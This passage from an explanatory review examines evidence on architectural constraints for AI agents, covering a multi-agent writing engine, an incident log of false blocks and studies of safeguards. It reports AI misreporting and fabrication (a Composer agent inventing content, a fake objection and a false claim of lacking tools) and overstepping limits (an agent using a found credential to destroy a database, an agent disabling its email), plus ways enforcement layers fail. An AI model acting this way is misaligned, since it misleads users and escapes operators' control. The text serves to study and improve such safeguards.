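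The talks describe practices similar to those in the interviews. Teams start with simple tasks, test thoroughly, and give agents more autonomy as feedback from production comes in. They also use policy-based safeguards to detect failures and keep agents within the rules. Speakers mentioned some problems, including unstable early deployments and projects that failed because they didn't fit a business need. But the talks probably underreport serious failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's data, because companies are unlikely to present them publicly.

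The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it appears, because both rely on people who were willing and allowed to discuss their systems, and developers who attend the same conferences may repeat the same advice. Checks by several models made it less likely that Su and colleagues misreported a talk, but could not show whether the speaker was right.

These studies would be more informative if interviewers asked more specific questions, such as how often a constraint blocked an action in the past month, how many of those blocks were mistakes, and what the agent did next. Interviewers could also look for teams that added or removed a constraint while keeping the same model, tasks and reviewers. If a team had logged its failures before and after the change, those logs could provide something close to an ablation.

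## One project in detail: 474 writing tasks under enforced separation of roles

Interviews and conference talks contain only what developers choose to tell, but one developer has published much more, including the source code, drafts and verdicts of a working system. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes the system, a group of AI document-writing agents called the Perseverance Composition Engine, and reports on 474 projects, most of them small writing tasks.

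Waites argues that structure can produce reliable results from unreliable components. Human institutions do this with fallible people. Auditors check accounts that somebody else prepared, and peer reviewers often judge papers without knowing who wrote them. But a reviewer can still look up the author. In software, a developer can rule this out by never giving an agent the means to find the information.

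The idea came from a prototype for writing cover letters and CVs. In the epilogue to a draft of the paper dated February 1, Waites recalls that the prototype's agents could see documents they were not supposed to use, and often used them however strongly the prompts forbade it. Waites then moved the restriction into the code. This is first-hand evidence that instructions were not enough in that prototype, although Waites does not say how many violations there were.

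### A writer, a fact-checker and a critic without sources

The engine has seven agents. Four of them take the user's instructions, route the work, organise documents and shorten long message histories. The other three write and review:

1. The Composer reads the task and the source documents and writes a draft.
2. The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and marks it as substantiated or fabricated. A single unsupported claim is enough for rejection, and a rejected draft goes back to the Composer with an explanation.
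3. The Critic, which has no function for retrieving the sources, gives a substantiated draft a score from 0 to 100.
4. If the score is below 85, the draft goes back with the Critic's comments. Otherwise the task ends.

Every document has a visibility label, and the software gives each agent functions to access only the categories its role permits. Waites withholds the sources from the Critic because a reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may excuse a draft that fails to present it. Withholding a tool in this way is the simplest type of architectural constraint. The software also enforces the Corroborator's rejections, but whether a rejection is correct depends on a language model's judgement.

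Source material might still reach the Critic indirectly. The paper's main text gives the Critic a function for listing feedback documents, which include the Corroborator's reports on what the sources do and don't support, but the appendix limits the Critic to two other categories. A month later, Waites (2026), in *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, rebuilt the same loop in a language whose compiler checks the connections between agents before they run. In that version, the Critic receives the draft and the fact-checker's commentary. The compiler can guarantee that no connection carries the source documents to the Critic, but it can't stop the commentary from quoting them.

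### Five rounds on an impossible task

The paper's main example is a task that the engine could not honestly complete. A user asked for a summary of a literature review that covered its themes, authors and conceptual frameworks, but the source was the transcript of a partly failed literature search, which contained only titles, authors' names and snippets.

| Round | What the Composer submitted | Corroborator's verdict | Critic's score |
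|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary with invented themes and frameworks | Fabricated | None |
| 2 | A statement that the source did not fit the task, and a request for clarification | Fabricated | None |
| 3 | A structured list of the papers | Substantiated | 28 |
| 4 | A refusal to invent a synthesis, with four alternatives for the user | Substantiated | 85 |
| 5 | A longer refusal, with ways to prevent the problem in future | Substantiated | 92 |

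Waites interprets this as progress from fabrication to honest refusal, driven by feedback from two reviewers with different information. The first rejection was clearly useful, since an invented summary could have misled anyone who relied on it. But the Composer admitted the problem in the next round, before the Critic had reviewed anything, so the Critic's lack of access to the sources can't explain why the Composer stopped inventing material. At most, the Critic's low score for the list of papers explains why the refusal became explicit and came with alternatives.

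The paper describes the refusal as "neither instructed nor individually incentivised", but according to its appendix, the Composer's prompt forbids fabrication and a prompt shared by all the agents tells them to acknowledge uncertainty instead. The paper also explains that the scoring made honest refusal the best option, which is an incentive. The Composer could also read material on institutional design during the task, and Waites acknowledges that this shaped the refusal's wording.

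An earlier case avoids that last problem because the agents had no access to the theory. In the February draft, Waites describes a request to correct a sentence so that it said the Concierge, one of the agents, remembers the conversation within a session. The Composer made the change and the fact-checker passed it. Over the next three rounds, the Composer invented an earlier objection, falsely claimed to lack the tools for checking, and reinterpreted the request to avoid carrying it out. The fact-checker rejected all three. In the fifth round, the Composer reported that the code showed no such memory and asked for clarification, and the fact-checker passed that response too.

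The fact-checker was right to reject the invented objection and the false claim about tools. But it also passed two incompatible accounts of the Concierge, at least one of which was wrong. According to the draft, the last verdict rewarded the Composer's integrity. If so, "substantiated" did not always mean that the sources supported the text. Similarly, "fabricated" in the second round of the other case did not mean that the Composer had made something up.

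### The published figures

The paper's figures come from several overlapping groups of projects and documents:

| What Waites counted | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Completed projects | 327 | 474 projects |
| Failed projects | 86 | 474 projects |
| Aborted projects | 60 | 474 projects |
| Projects with at least one fact-checking verdict | 167 | 474 projects |
| Projects with complete review cycles and scores | 98 | 474 projects |
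| Documents judged fabricated | 381 | 733 documents checked |
| Documents judged substantiated | 352 | 733 documents checked |

The remaining project was still running. In the 98 projects with scores, the Critic's score rose an average of 24.9 points from the first scored draft to the last (95 percent interval, 20.3 to 29.6).

Only 167 projects had a recorded verdict, so at least 160 of the 327 completed projects had none. Some may not have needed one because they only organised documents, but the 69 percent completion rate still doesn't measure the share of drafts that passed both reviewers.

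The projects were also closely related. Waites says that the engine ran them during the paper's development, and that writing the paper took about 500 projects. So many of the 474 were probably parts of a single document, written for the same person from overlapping sources. Accounting for this would widen the confidence interval.

The engine was cheap to run. Model fees for the core writing loop came to $149.22, or about 46 cents per completed project when the fees for failed projects are included. Waites gives $500 as a more realistic total with planning and development, or about $1.50 per completed project, not counting anyone's time. The paper doesn't report what a single agent would cost for the same work, so the extra cost of separating the roles is unknown.

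### What a 52 percent rejection rate can mean

The Corroborator rejected 52 percent of the documents it checked. The paper treats this near-even split as a sign of "genuine quality control", because the Corroborator neither approved nor rejected everything. But very different checkers could produce the same split:

| Drafts that really contain a fabrication | Fabricated drafts missed | Sound drafts wrongly rejected | Drafts rejected |
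|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| 20% | 0% | 40% | 52% |
| 65% | 20% | 0% | 52% |
| Any share | 48% | 52% | 52% |

The first checker is perfect, and the last one rejects 52 percent of drafts at random. Flipping a coin for each of the 733 documents would produce at least 381 rejections about 15 percent of the time. The rejection rate is therefore no evidence that the Corroborator did better than a coin, though it almost certainly did, since its written objections are often specific and sensible.

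The rate also depends on how long the drafts are, because one unsupported claim is enough for rejection. If the Corroborator objected to 3 percent of claims, whether or not they were true, it would reject about half of drafts with 24 claims.

Measuring the Corroborator's accuracy would require people to label a sample of claims independently. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) used labelled claims from papers written by AI research agents to test a checker running on Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than Waites had. The checker accepted 19 (36 percent) of the 53 claims that could not be traced to a source. Rejection rates also vary with the choice of checker. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two checkers examined the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One classed 28.8 percent as unsupported and the other 11.0 percent.

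The paper's evidence of accuracy is a case in which the Corroborator rejected drafts in six consecutive projects. The drafts described how the engine stores and reuses earlier work. One draft claimed that agents routinely use document metadata to decide what is relevant, and the Corroborator objected that no tool for this existed. The paper concludes that all six rejections were correct because the documentation did not support the claims, even where the features existed.

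In the February epilogue, Waites is less satisfied, writing that the engine's observed behaviour contained evidence for the use of metadata but that the fact-checker could not see it. The disagreement is about the standard for judging the rejections. They were correct if the Corroborator's job is to reject whatever the supplied documents don't support, but some were probably false blocks if its job is to reject false statements.

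### Why accepted drafts end with high scores

The average gain of 24.9 points is weaker evidence that feedback improved the drafts than it appears, because revision stops when the Critic's score reaches 85. Every accepted draft therefore ends at 85 or above, however low its first version scored.

Suppose revision changed nothing and the Critic picked each score at random between 40 and 100. First drafts would average 70 points. A quarter of all scores would be 85 or higher, so a project would take four rounds on average. Accepted drafts would average 92.5, a gain of 22.5 points. The paper reports a gain of 24.9 points and an average of 4.3 rounds. The Critic's scores were surely not random, and some drafts must have improved, but stopping at the first score of 85 or higher can create a gain of that size by itself.

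The paper also reports an average improvement of 79 percent. Averaging percentages gives extra weight to projects with low first scores, since a rise from 20 to 85 counts as 325 percent and a rise from 75 to 85 as 13 percent. The impossible task counts as a 229 percent improvement, from 28 to 92, although the user never received the summary. Waites defines the score as the estimated likelihood that a reputable journal would accept the draft. No journal would publish a refusal as a literature summary, so the Critic's score for this task measured something else.

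A fairer test would give the first and last drafts to new judges in random order, without revealing which was which. Waites has published the drafts, so other researchers could run this test without rerunning the engine.

### Judges from the same family, and a human in charge

The Composer, Corroborator and Critic all ran on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. Studies disagree on whether AI judges favour models from their own family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found in a medical test that every judging model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and that hiding the author made little difference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found a preference for models of the same family. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of the three families it tested.

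A constant preference would not explain the rise in the Critic's scores, because it would lift first and last drafts equally. Shared mistakes are a more serious concern. If the Composer misreads a source in a way typical of Claude models, the Corroborator may misread it the same way and pass the claim. Withholding documents from the Critic can't prevent this, because the Critic never checks claims against the sources.

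People also supervised the work throughout. Users set the tasks, supplied the sources, reviewed the results and decided when to finish or abandon a project. At least once, a person settled a disagreement between the agents. Waites accepted the Composer's version of the case study about the six rejections for the February draft, despite the Critic's objections. The published results therefore reflect the agents' work under human supervision.

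The engine also drafted the paper about itself from its source code and Waites's notes, so its own agents helped write and check the account of how well they work. Waites discloses the engine's role before the introduction and takes responsibility for the research. The appendix includes an instruction that the Corroborator "need not object" to certain claims about the software, because the human author vouches for them. That is a reasonable decision for an author, but it means a person exempted part of the paper from the engine's own fact-check.

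### The missing comparison

Waites did not compare the engine with a version that lacked the separation. The early prototype lacked it, but Waites gives no figures for the quality of its documents. The first rejection on the impossible task shows that a fact-checker with access to the sources can stop a fabrication, but one agent prompted first to write and then to check might have stopped it too. The engine also hides the sources from the Critic, and the effect of this on the finished documents is unknown.

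Studies of other systems give mixed evidence. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under different conditions. The scores combine the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were real:

| What the reviewer could see | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the finished piece, in a new session | 28.6% |
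| The whole history of writing it | 27.1% |
| The finished piece and the original request, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole history and a first review | 21.7% |

Review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review in the old session. The second result depends on excluding one run whose records Song could not verify. The third condition scored lower than a single review with the full history. It is the closest to Waites's Critic, which sees the draft and the task. This comparison is loose because Song's reviewers looked for planted errors, while the Critic mainly judges how well a draft argues its case.

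*LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging result for short science-fiction stories. Three agents commented on each other's first drafts, then revised without seeing each other's revisions. An AI judge scored their stories 4.00 out of 5 on average across five criteria, compared with 3.54 for a single agent writing one draft. But agents that read each other's drafts freely scored 3.84, so about two thirds of the gain did not require hiding anything. The remaining third may come from the written comments, which the agents that read freely did not exchange in the same form.

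### Waites's replies and proposed tests

Waites accepts much of this criticism in advance and describes the results as observations that motivate investigation, not as definitive evidence. The paper acknowledges that they come from one model family and one kind of work, under constant supervision and without controlled experiments. Waites paid for the project personally and estimates that proper validation would take about two person-years, plus computing costs.

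Waites responds to the problem of a system describing itself by arguing that several kinds of evidence agree. The refusal also occurred in the earlier case, without access to the theory, and rejection and revision occurred across many projects. Both points are fair, but they support the claim that the engine behaves this way, not that the separation causes this behavior. Waites also cites the six rejections as a case where the engine was not describing itself, although those drafts were about the engine's own features.

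The records establish that the engine ran on real writing tasks at low cost and that its fact-checker often sent drafts back. If the software worked as described, the Critic also had no function for opening the sources, which supports the claim that the mechanism enforces its rule. No one has tested whether the separation led to better documents.

Waites proposes three tests:

- **Ablation.** Compare the engine with a single agent that does all the writing and checking, and with a version in which agents receive instructions about what to read but the software enforces nothing.
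- **Other models.** Repeat the same tasks with models such as Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral.
- **Other domains.** Apply the same structure to work other than writing documents.

The instruction-only version is the most useful because it would isolate the effect of enforcement, while the single-agent version would change both the number of agents and their access. Another useful version would give the Critic the missing function and permission to read the sources, and change nothing else. All of these comparisons need outside judges. If success were still measured by the Corroborator's verdicts and the Critic's scores, changing the Critic's access could change the scores without changing the documents.

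*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) reports an ablation of this form on a simulated settlement. The two versions differed in a single rule about how the settlement records evidence, and both ran from the same eleven starting conditions. With the rule, false accusations fell from 44 to 4 of 107 verdicts. The simulation's own record of events determined which verdicts were correct, so no model had to judge them. The inhabitants followed fixed rules instead of running on language models, so the result is weak evidence about writing agents, but the design would suit Waites's engine well.

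The ablation should now be easier to run. The public release described on the *Perseverance Composition Engine* package page keeps 85 as the typical threshold but moves the access rules into a policy file that operators can edit. A researcher could change the Critic's permissions there to give it access to the sources, but an operator could also do so by mistake and remove the separation. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the study or reply to it.

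## What studies of a single system can and cannot establish

Nobody has yet run the ablation that Waites proposed for the writing engine, but several other developers published detailed studies of their own agent systems in 2026. These studies describe real faults in working software, often with their causes and consequences. However, what happened in one system may never happen in another, and case-study researchers have long disagreed about how much this limits what a single case can show.

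### Generalising to a theory

In a passage quoted by BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, the methodologist Robert Yin argues that neither a case study nor an experiment is a sample from a population, so neither can show how often something happens. Both can support or challenge a theory. Yin calls this analytic generalisation, in which the researcher first shows how the findings bear on a theory, then uses the theory to identify other situations where similar events might occur.

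The loss of PocketOS's database can be read as support for the theory that limiting an agent's credentials gives no protection if the agent can find a more powerful credential. The theory applies wherever an agent can read files that contain access tokens, so other operators have good reason to search for such files. But the incident does not show how many would find any.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that a single case can also support a general conclusion if researchers choose it well. In one of his examples, a clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents at work cause brain damage. It studied a workplace that followed every safety regulation rather than a typical one. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case, because if workers there had brain damage from solvents, workers at less careful companies probably did too.

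A constraint's failure is most informative when the operator was careful and the conditions were easy. Anthropic and its supplier, both specialists, did not notice that test environments were online, which suggests that less specialised operators could easily make the same mistake. Success is more informative when the conditions are hard, for example when a determined attacker targets a badly organised system.

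It can be hard to tell in advance whether a case is critical. Flyvbjerg chose the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning seemed stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark. If political power could override planning in Aalborg, it could probably do so in any Danish city. Halfway through the research, he found that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also unusually powerful, so the argument no longer held. Developers who study their own systems have even less choice of case, because they usually write about the system they have.

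### What one failure or one success can prove

Flyvbjerg also points out that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Sarmiento, Whelan and Sprenger (2018), in *Case Studies and Popperian Falsification*, agree but add a condition, which is that a single observation can refute only a claim about every case. This creates an asymmetry between claims about constraints:

| Claim | Effect of one failure | Effect of one success |
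|---|---|---|
| The constraint never fails | Refutes it | Hardly supports it |
| The constraint fails at most once in 10,000 demands | Does not refute it | Hardly supports it |
| The constraint cannot work at all | Hardly supports it | Refutes it |

A layer that misses forbidden calls at a rate of exactly one in 10,000 meets the second claim, but it has a 63 percent chance of missing at least one of its first 10,000. A single success is even weaker evidence of reliability, because under the zero-failure formula it is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 percent.

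One concrete counterexample is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, as *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes. In that study, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents and trying to break them. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, permanent storage and a command line. The paper describes eleven cases, including one in which an agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret without properly checking that the secret was gone.

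Those cases refute the claim that such agents can safely have this much access. They provide much less evidence about architectural constraints, because the agents had almost no such constraints. Each agent ran on an isolated virtual machine but could use any tool there and even rewrite its own operating instructions. Failures were most likely under these conditions, so the cases are weak evidence about agents with fewer permissions.

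*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a system in which agents cannot write files. They propose changes in a fixed format, and ordinary code validates each proposal before applying it. Agents used the system to build a web page in nine tasks and to complete 31 of the 50 tasks planned for a clinic's dashboard. The validator rejected nothing in either project, and dos Santos Filho takes this as a sign that the fixed format kept the agents within the rules.

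That may be right, but it means the validator never had to stop a violation, so the record puts no upper limit on the share of violations it would miss. A rejection might not even have appeared in the second project's log, because none of the log's five event types was a rejection.

### Agent Mesh and its 147 incidents

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) provides a much richer record. It analyses 147 incidents over 81 identified runs of a platform whose agents write, test and repair software from a description of what it should do. The agents have seven tools and no command line. The team that built the platform recorded the incidents as it diagnosed them, before anyone planned a paper, and took the costs from saved records instead of memory.

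In many of the incidents, safeguards monitored the wrong signal. One agent made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Every call succeeded, so the safeguards that counted errors detected nothing, and the loop ended only when a person stopped the run.

Another safeguard, a stall detector, was supposed to stop repairs that were making no progress by comparing the failures reported after each attempt with earlier ones. For one class of failure, however, it compared only the name of the failing check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. It therefore stopped every such repair in the third round. In one run, all six components worked at one point, but only three worked at the end. The detector had stopped work on a component that needed only one missing dictionary key to pass its last two failing tests.

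### How the team checked its explanations

A plausible explanation of an incident can easily be wrong, especially when it comes from the people who built the system. Shaikh and colleagues used three checks to guard against this.

The first was to undo a fix and see whether the failure came back. For the stall detector, the team replayed recorded repairs. Without the correction, the detector again stopped a repair in the third round even though it was making progress. The team also removed a related part of the code, and a repair that was stuck then continued indefinitely. These tests show that the corrected detector can tell the two recorded repairs apart, and that it needs both pieces of code to do so.

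Undoing a fix tests whether it was what stopped the failure. If something else changed that week was responsible, the failure would not return. Shaikh and colleagues reproduced failures in this way for most of the incidents, but not all. They also tested new safeguards by reintroducing the original fault and requiring the safeguard to catch it, and they deleted two safeguards that no such change could trigger.

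The second check was a prediction about one incident. Before the next run, the team used its diagnosis to calculate the value a failing test should produce after the correction. The run produced that value, which appeared three times in all. An explanation invented to fit known facts would be unlikely to predict the value correctly. This check is stronger than most incident reports offer, although it covers only one of 147 incidents.

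The team also recorded diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. It had blamed one component for publishing events twice, but measurements showed that the component was working correctly. It had also suspected that a retry mechanism was missing, but the mechanism had run twice. Shaikh and colleagues argue that readers should not trust a collection of incidents with no withdrawn diagnoses. Flyvbjerg describes a similar habit of Charles Darwin's, who immediately wrote down every fact that contradicted his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

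These checks make the individual explanations credible, but the study doesn't report the total number of runs or tool calls, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The log also leaves out many routine failures that staff fixed without comment.

### Correct work that the enforcement layer blocked

The finding that Shaikh and colleagues consider most transferable is one they did not expect. In twelve incidents, they report, the enforcement layer blocked correct work. Four of them show how different the causes were:

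| What the layer did | Cost | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited a repair to certain files | 107 agent turns, no accepted writes, component lost | The defect was in a different file |
| Rejected a common way of writing a class | 16 rejected writes in four services | The software framework's own documentation recommends it |
| Tested a finished application without the login details it expected | Six repair attempts over about an hour | The application was right to refuse access |
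| Demanded a record that the platform had not produced in this mode | A working, approved run failed | The record was not needed in this mode |

In the most striking case, the platform predicted which files contained a defect and let the agent read and write only those. The prediction was wrong, so the agent could not open the file that needed repair, and it used 107 turns without getting any change accepted.

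This is enough to show that a false block can cause more than a short delay. An agent that cannot satisfy a mistaken rule may use up its whole budget trying, and any safeguard that monitors its progress will then attribute the failure to the agent.

The count of twelve includes more than false blocks in the sense used here. It also covers the stall detector, a rule that sent repairs to the wrong components, and an appeal that the layer wrongly accepted. Twelve out of 147 is a share of recorded incidents, so it is not a false-block rate.

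Shaikh and colleagues go further and call blocking correct work, rather than permitting a forbidden action, the characteristic failure of an enforcement layer for such agents. Their log can't support that comparison. Someone investigates when a blocked agent stops making progress, but an agent that gets a forbidden action past the layer may finish its task normally, so nobody opens an incident. The log would therefore contain mostly false blocks even if missed violations were more common. They also acknowledge that their platform enforces unusually many rules, which gives it more opportunities to block correct work.

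The team's main remedy takes about 36 milliseconds to run, so other operators could copy it. At startup, the platform runs 13 of its checks on a collection of work known to be correct, and it aborts if any check rejects an item. This can catch only mistakes that the collection covers, but it catches them before an agent wastes any effort.

A second remedy is riskier. If the layer has refused an agent access to a file twice during a repair, it now grants the third request, on the assumption that an agent that keeps naming a file in its own component is probably right about the defect. This happened five times in one run, and one of the files had caused a component to fail the day before. Granting the request is sensible when the limit is only a guess about where a bug is. It would be a serious mistake in a rule that protects production data, because any agent could gain access by asking three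 times.

### Switching off checks in production

The platform normally divides the work on each component into small pieces, confirms that the tests fail before the code exists, examines the tests, and freezes them. One component was too large to divide, so the team added a mode that skips these steps. Shaikh and colleagues treat the runs in this mode as an ablation in production.

The runs without the checks were the first to reach a working preview in a web browser, and Shaikh and colleagues accept that the ablation therefore does not show that the checks are necessary for delivering software. It also doesn't show that the checks were harmful, because the team decided whether to use them based on the component's size, so the two groups of runs involved different work, and the platform was changing throughout.

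Shaikh and colleagues use the ablation mainly to find out what each check had been doing. Without the division into pieces, for example, the platform accepted a component with a complexity score of 120 when the limit was 6. But the checks had not been preventing every defect that surfaced. The final verifier rejected a fully working run because it required a record that only the freezing step creates. This exposed a hidden dependence between two parts of the platform, but it doesn't show a benefit of freezing the tests. Running the same components in both modes, on the same platform version and in random order, would be a much better test of whether the checks help.

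Shaikh and colleagues report no significance tests. Such tests calculate how easily chance could produce a result, given a known way of drawing the sample or assigning the treatment. The team did not select the incidents at random or observe them independently, so they call significance testing here a category error. They also decline to report how many of the 147 incidents fall into each category, because the people who diagnosed the incidents would have to assign the categories afterwards. After one change, a particular fault disturbed two components instead of five, but they warn against reading this as the size of the change's effect.

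This restraint is right for an incident log, but statistics can still be useful in a study of one system. If the team had randomly assigned components to the two modes, it could have tested the difference between them, although the result would apply only to that platform and its mix of work.

### Three smaller studies

*Beyond the Agent Harness* (Hua, 2026) describes a pipeline that runs coding agents for six projects, mostly in healthcare and elderly care. Hua designed and evaluated the pipeline and operates it alone. The main software history covers about four weeks. Under one of the pipeline's architectural constraints, a machine outside the agent's sandbox checks finished work and signs a receipt if it passes. The pipeline should accept only a valid receipt for the right version of the code.

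In drills, the pipeline rejected receipts that were altered, expired or issued for different code, and it accepted the genuine one. Hua states that the rejection logic worked in the cases tested, but that there are no production figures to show that it reduced the amount of defective work getting through. No drill had an agent try to reach the machine that signs the receipts.

Hua also used 48 runs to compare two versions of the same coding agent setup. Each completed all ten of its writing tasks. Hua calculates that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 percent, even if the runs were independent. The two versions did not differ in their constraints, so the comparison is not evidence about constraints.

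*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a pilot system for financial institutions. Its developers wanted to change an agent's personality and tone without affecting its audited work, so they put the two in separate parts of the software. Xi made five changes to the personality, the last of which told the agent to skip approvals and rewrite the audit log. None led to a new approval or review of completed work. Xi acknowledges that the design guaranteed this result and that any other result would have meant a programming error.

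The comparison with an older version is more informative. Xi ran the same kind of test on a recovered build from before the separation was enforced. The personality changes had no effect on the audited steps there either, because nobody had connected the two. When Xi deliberately connected them, the agent's wording changed, but its sequence of tools and its approvals did not. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have found no benefit from the new architecture. The benefit is that the architecture enforces a separation that used to be accidental and that a later change could have removed.

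Xi then repeated the test with coding agents in a separate program, running five models for five rounds each. The steps stayed the same in all 25 rounds with the separation in place. When the personality was connected to the steps, an instruction to skip testing changed them in all 25 rounds, which shows that the test could detect an effect.

*Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026) combines industrial accounts with experiments. One company's payroll agent could attach a valid identifier to the wrong record. Another company's agent published maps that users could not open, although the server reported success. Neither account includes failure rates from before and after the repair. The researchers therefore built small imitations of these two systems and of a proposed system for sharing files between agents, then switched two groups of safeguards on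 and off.

The first group checks information, for example whether an identifier belongs to the intended record or whether a published map really opens. The second controls execution, for example by enforcing the order of steps and preventing a restarted agent from repeating an update. Each system faced 12 scenarios, most of them with deliberate faults. The table gives the number that it handled correctly, either by completing the task or by rightly refusing, followed by the number in which it wrongly reported success:

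| System | No safeguards | Information checks only | Execution controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | 2 correct, 8 false | 6 correct, 6 false | 6 correct, 4 false | 11 correct, 1 false |
| Shared files | 2 correct, 5 false | 6 correct, 2 false | 7 correct, 5 false | 11 correct, 1 false |
| Map publishing | 1 correct, 8 false | 4 correct, 1 false | 2 correct, 10 false | 11 correct, 1 false |

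Execution controls alone made the map system more misleading. Retries got it past temporary publishing errors, and it then reported success for maps that nobody had inspected. An operator who added only retries could see more reported successes but also end up with more unusable maps.

All three systems failed the last scenario even with both groups of safeguards, because the information they relied on was wrong. The safeguards enforced their rules, but the harm still occurred, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' tests of hazards that the safety conditions did not cover.

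The experiment's 2,160 runs provide evidence from only 36 distinct scenarios, because the ten variants of each scenario always gave the same result. Huang and colleagues chose the faults because the safeguards should handle them, and they report no significance tests for that reason. The runs involved no language model, so they show what the safeguards do with a given action, but not how often an agent would propose it or what the agent would try after a refusal.

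### What makes such evidence stronger

The weaknesses of these studies point to six features that would make evidence from a single system more convincing.

Researchers should fix the outcomes in advance, so they can't choose a definition of success that suits the results. Advance checks can still miss faults. Hua wrote 73 checks for one defect before two different systems delivered their repairs, and both repairs passed all of them. However, one repair still left a clarification request on a page after the user had answered, which no check covered. In Xi's study, which lacked a fixed standard, two design checks would have failed under their original wording but passed under a revised interpretation. Xi reports both readings, so readers can decide for themselves.

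Independent judges matter because a scoring method can favour the design under test. Huang and colleagues re-examined an older experiment in which a model extracted legal obligations from financial guidelines. One elaborate design had scored 0.64, against 0.43 for a single pass. When the researchers removed the credit for citing the right section of the source, the elaborate design's score fell to 0.29, while the single pass stayed at 0.43. The original scoring had given credit for something the elaborate design was built to preserve. A separate program confirmed the results of all 2,160 runs in the newer experiment, but the same AI-assisted process produced both programs, so they could share mistakes.

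Switching the constraint off and on shows what it contributes, provided that the tasks, the model and the final judge stay the same. Hua proposes a good version of this test for the signed receipts. The same checks would run either inside or outside the agent's reach, and every task would get the same final inspection. Without that inspection, moving the checks outside could appear to increase failures because it revealed more of them.

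Full logs should include the conditions of each test and the runs in which nothing went wrong. One of Hua's test suites gave different results in two sandboxes. Hua classifies the cause as undetermined, rather than attributing it to the obvious explanation, the change of sandbox, because the records did not show whether the code was the same or which individual tests had failed. Detailed records also help to catch mistakes in the write-up. Hua recalculated the 48-run comparison from the original data and found that an earlier summary had swapped some results between the two versions.

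Reported failures let readers tell whether a study's successes were selectively reported. Xi lists every attempt by each model, including eight by one model that never completed the financial task. Four of those attempts failed because of connection errors and four because the model kept repeating its searches. Omitting these eight attempts would have made the system appear to work with every model tested.

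The remaining feature is replication by another team. Yin considers the findings of a single case far easier to generalise when other case studies produce similar results, as BetterEvaluation also notes. Shaikh and colleagues report that the same design rule emerged separately in two parts of their platform, which they regard as evidence that the rule reflects the problem and not one team's habits. But an outside team's experience would be much stronger evidence, because both parts belong to one platform. Xi's test with coding agents covers a new kind of work, but the same person designed and ran it.

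| Feature | Shaikh and colleagues | Hua | Xi | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes fixed in advance | For one incident | For some comparisons | Partly, with two checks reinterpreted | Before the main run, but after a trial run |
| Independent judges | No | No | No | No |
| Constraint switched off and on | Some fixes, and a group of checks on different work | No | Yes, in tests | Yes, in small imitations |
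| Full logs with denominators | No | For the 48-run comparison | For the tests | For the experiment |
| Reported failures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replication by another team | No | No | No | No |

All four studies report their failures openly, which requires little beyond honesty. None has independent judges or an outside replication, both of which require other people's time. Waites's study of the writing engine has the same two gaps.

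The table also shows a trade-off between realism and control. Shaikh and colleagues studied a platform in production, where they could not hold the work constant, while Huang and colleagues had to remove the language model to hold everything constant. Shaikh and colleagues have designed a controlled experiment that would narrow this gap. Two versions of an agent system would receive the same work and the same deliberate faults, one using ordinary retry and timeout rules and the other using the safeguards the team developed from its incidents. The experiment would measure how often agents repeat an action that has already taken effect and how much work each fault destroys. If neither is a material problem, the team intends to abandon the project. It still has to build some of the instruments, including a record of how much each agent's work costs.

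## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

Proofs, benchmarks, live measurements and incident reviews provide different evidence about a constraint, so an operator who wants to deploy an agent has to combine them. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power already write such arguments, usually called safety cases.

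### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the software blocks every unapproved refund above $100". Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a relevant fact. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers divide a large claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support directly.

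People can easily leave out of an assurance case the argument that links the evidence to the claims. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) warns that claims and evidence without a sound argument give only the appearance of assurance. Suppose a shop tests its refund agent in 500 simulated conversations and sees no overpayment. The result supports a claim about next month's customers only if someone can explain why the simulated customers resemble them.

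A good case also states its doubts, which are the reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

### A refund limit as an example

For example, an online shop might require that its customer-service agent never issue a refund above $100 without an employee's approval. A check in ordinary code sits between the agent and the payment company. It blocks any request above $100 unless it finds an approval for that order and amount.

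Before collecting evidence, the shop has to decide whether the $100 limit applies to each refund or to the whole order. Two refunds of $60 on the same order would each pass the check, although together they exceed $100. The main claim could therefore be that this version of the agent can handle the shop's refunds without returning more than $100 on any order unless an employee has approved it. The claim includes handling refunds because an agent that refused every customer would also stay within the limit.

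| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks every single request above $100 that lacks a valid approval | Proof about the check's code | Other code may give it the amount in the wrong currency |
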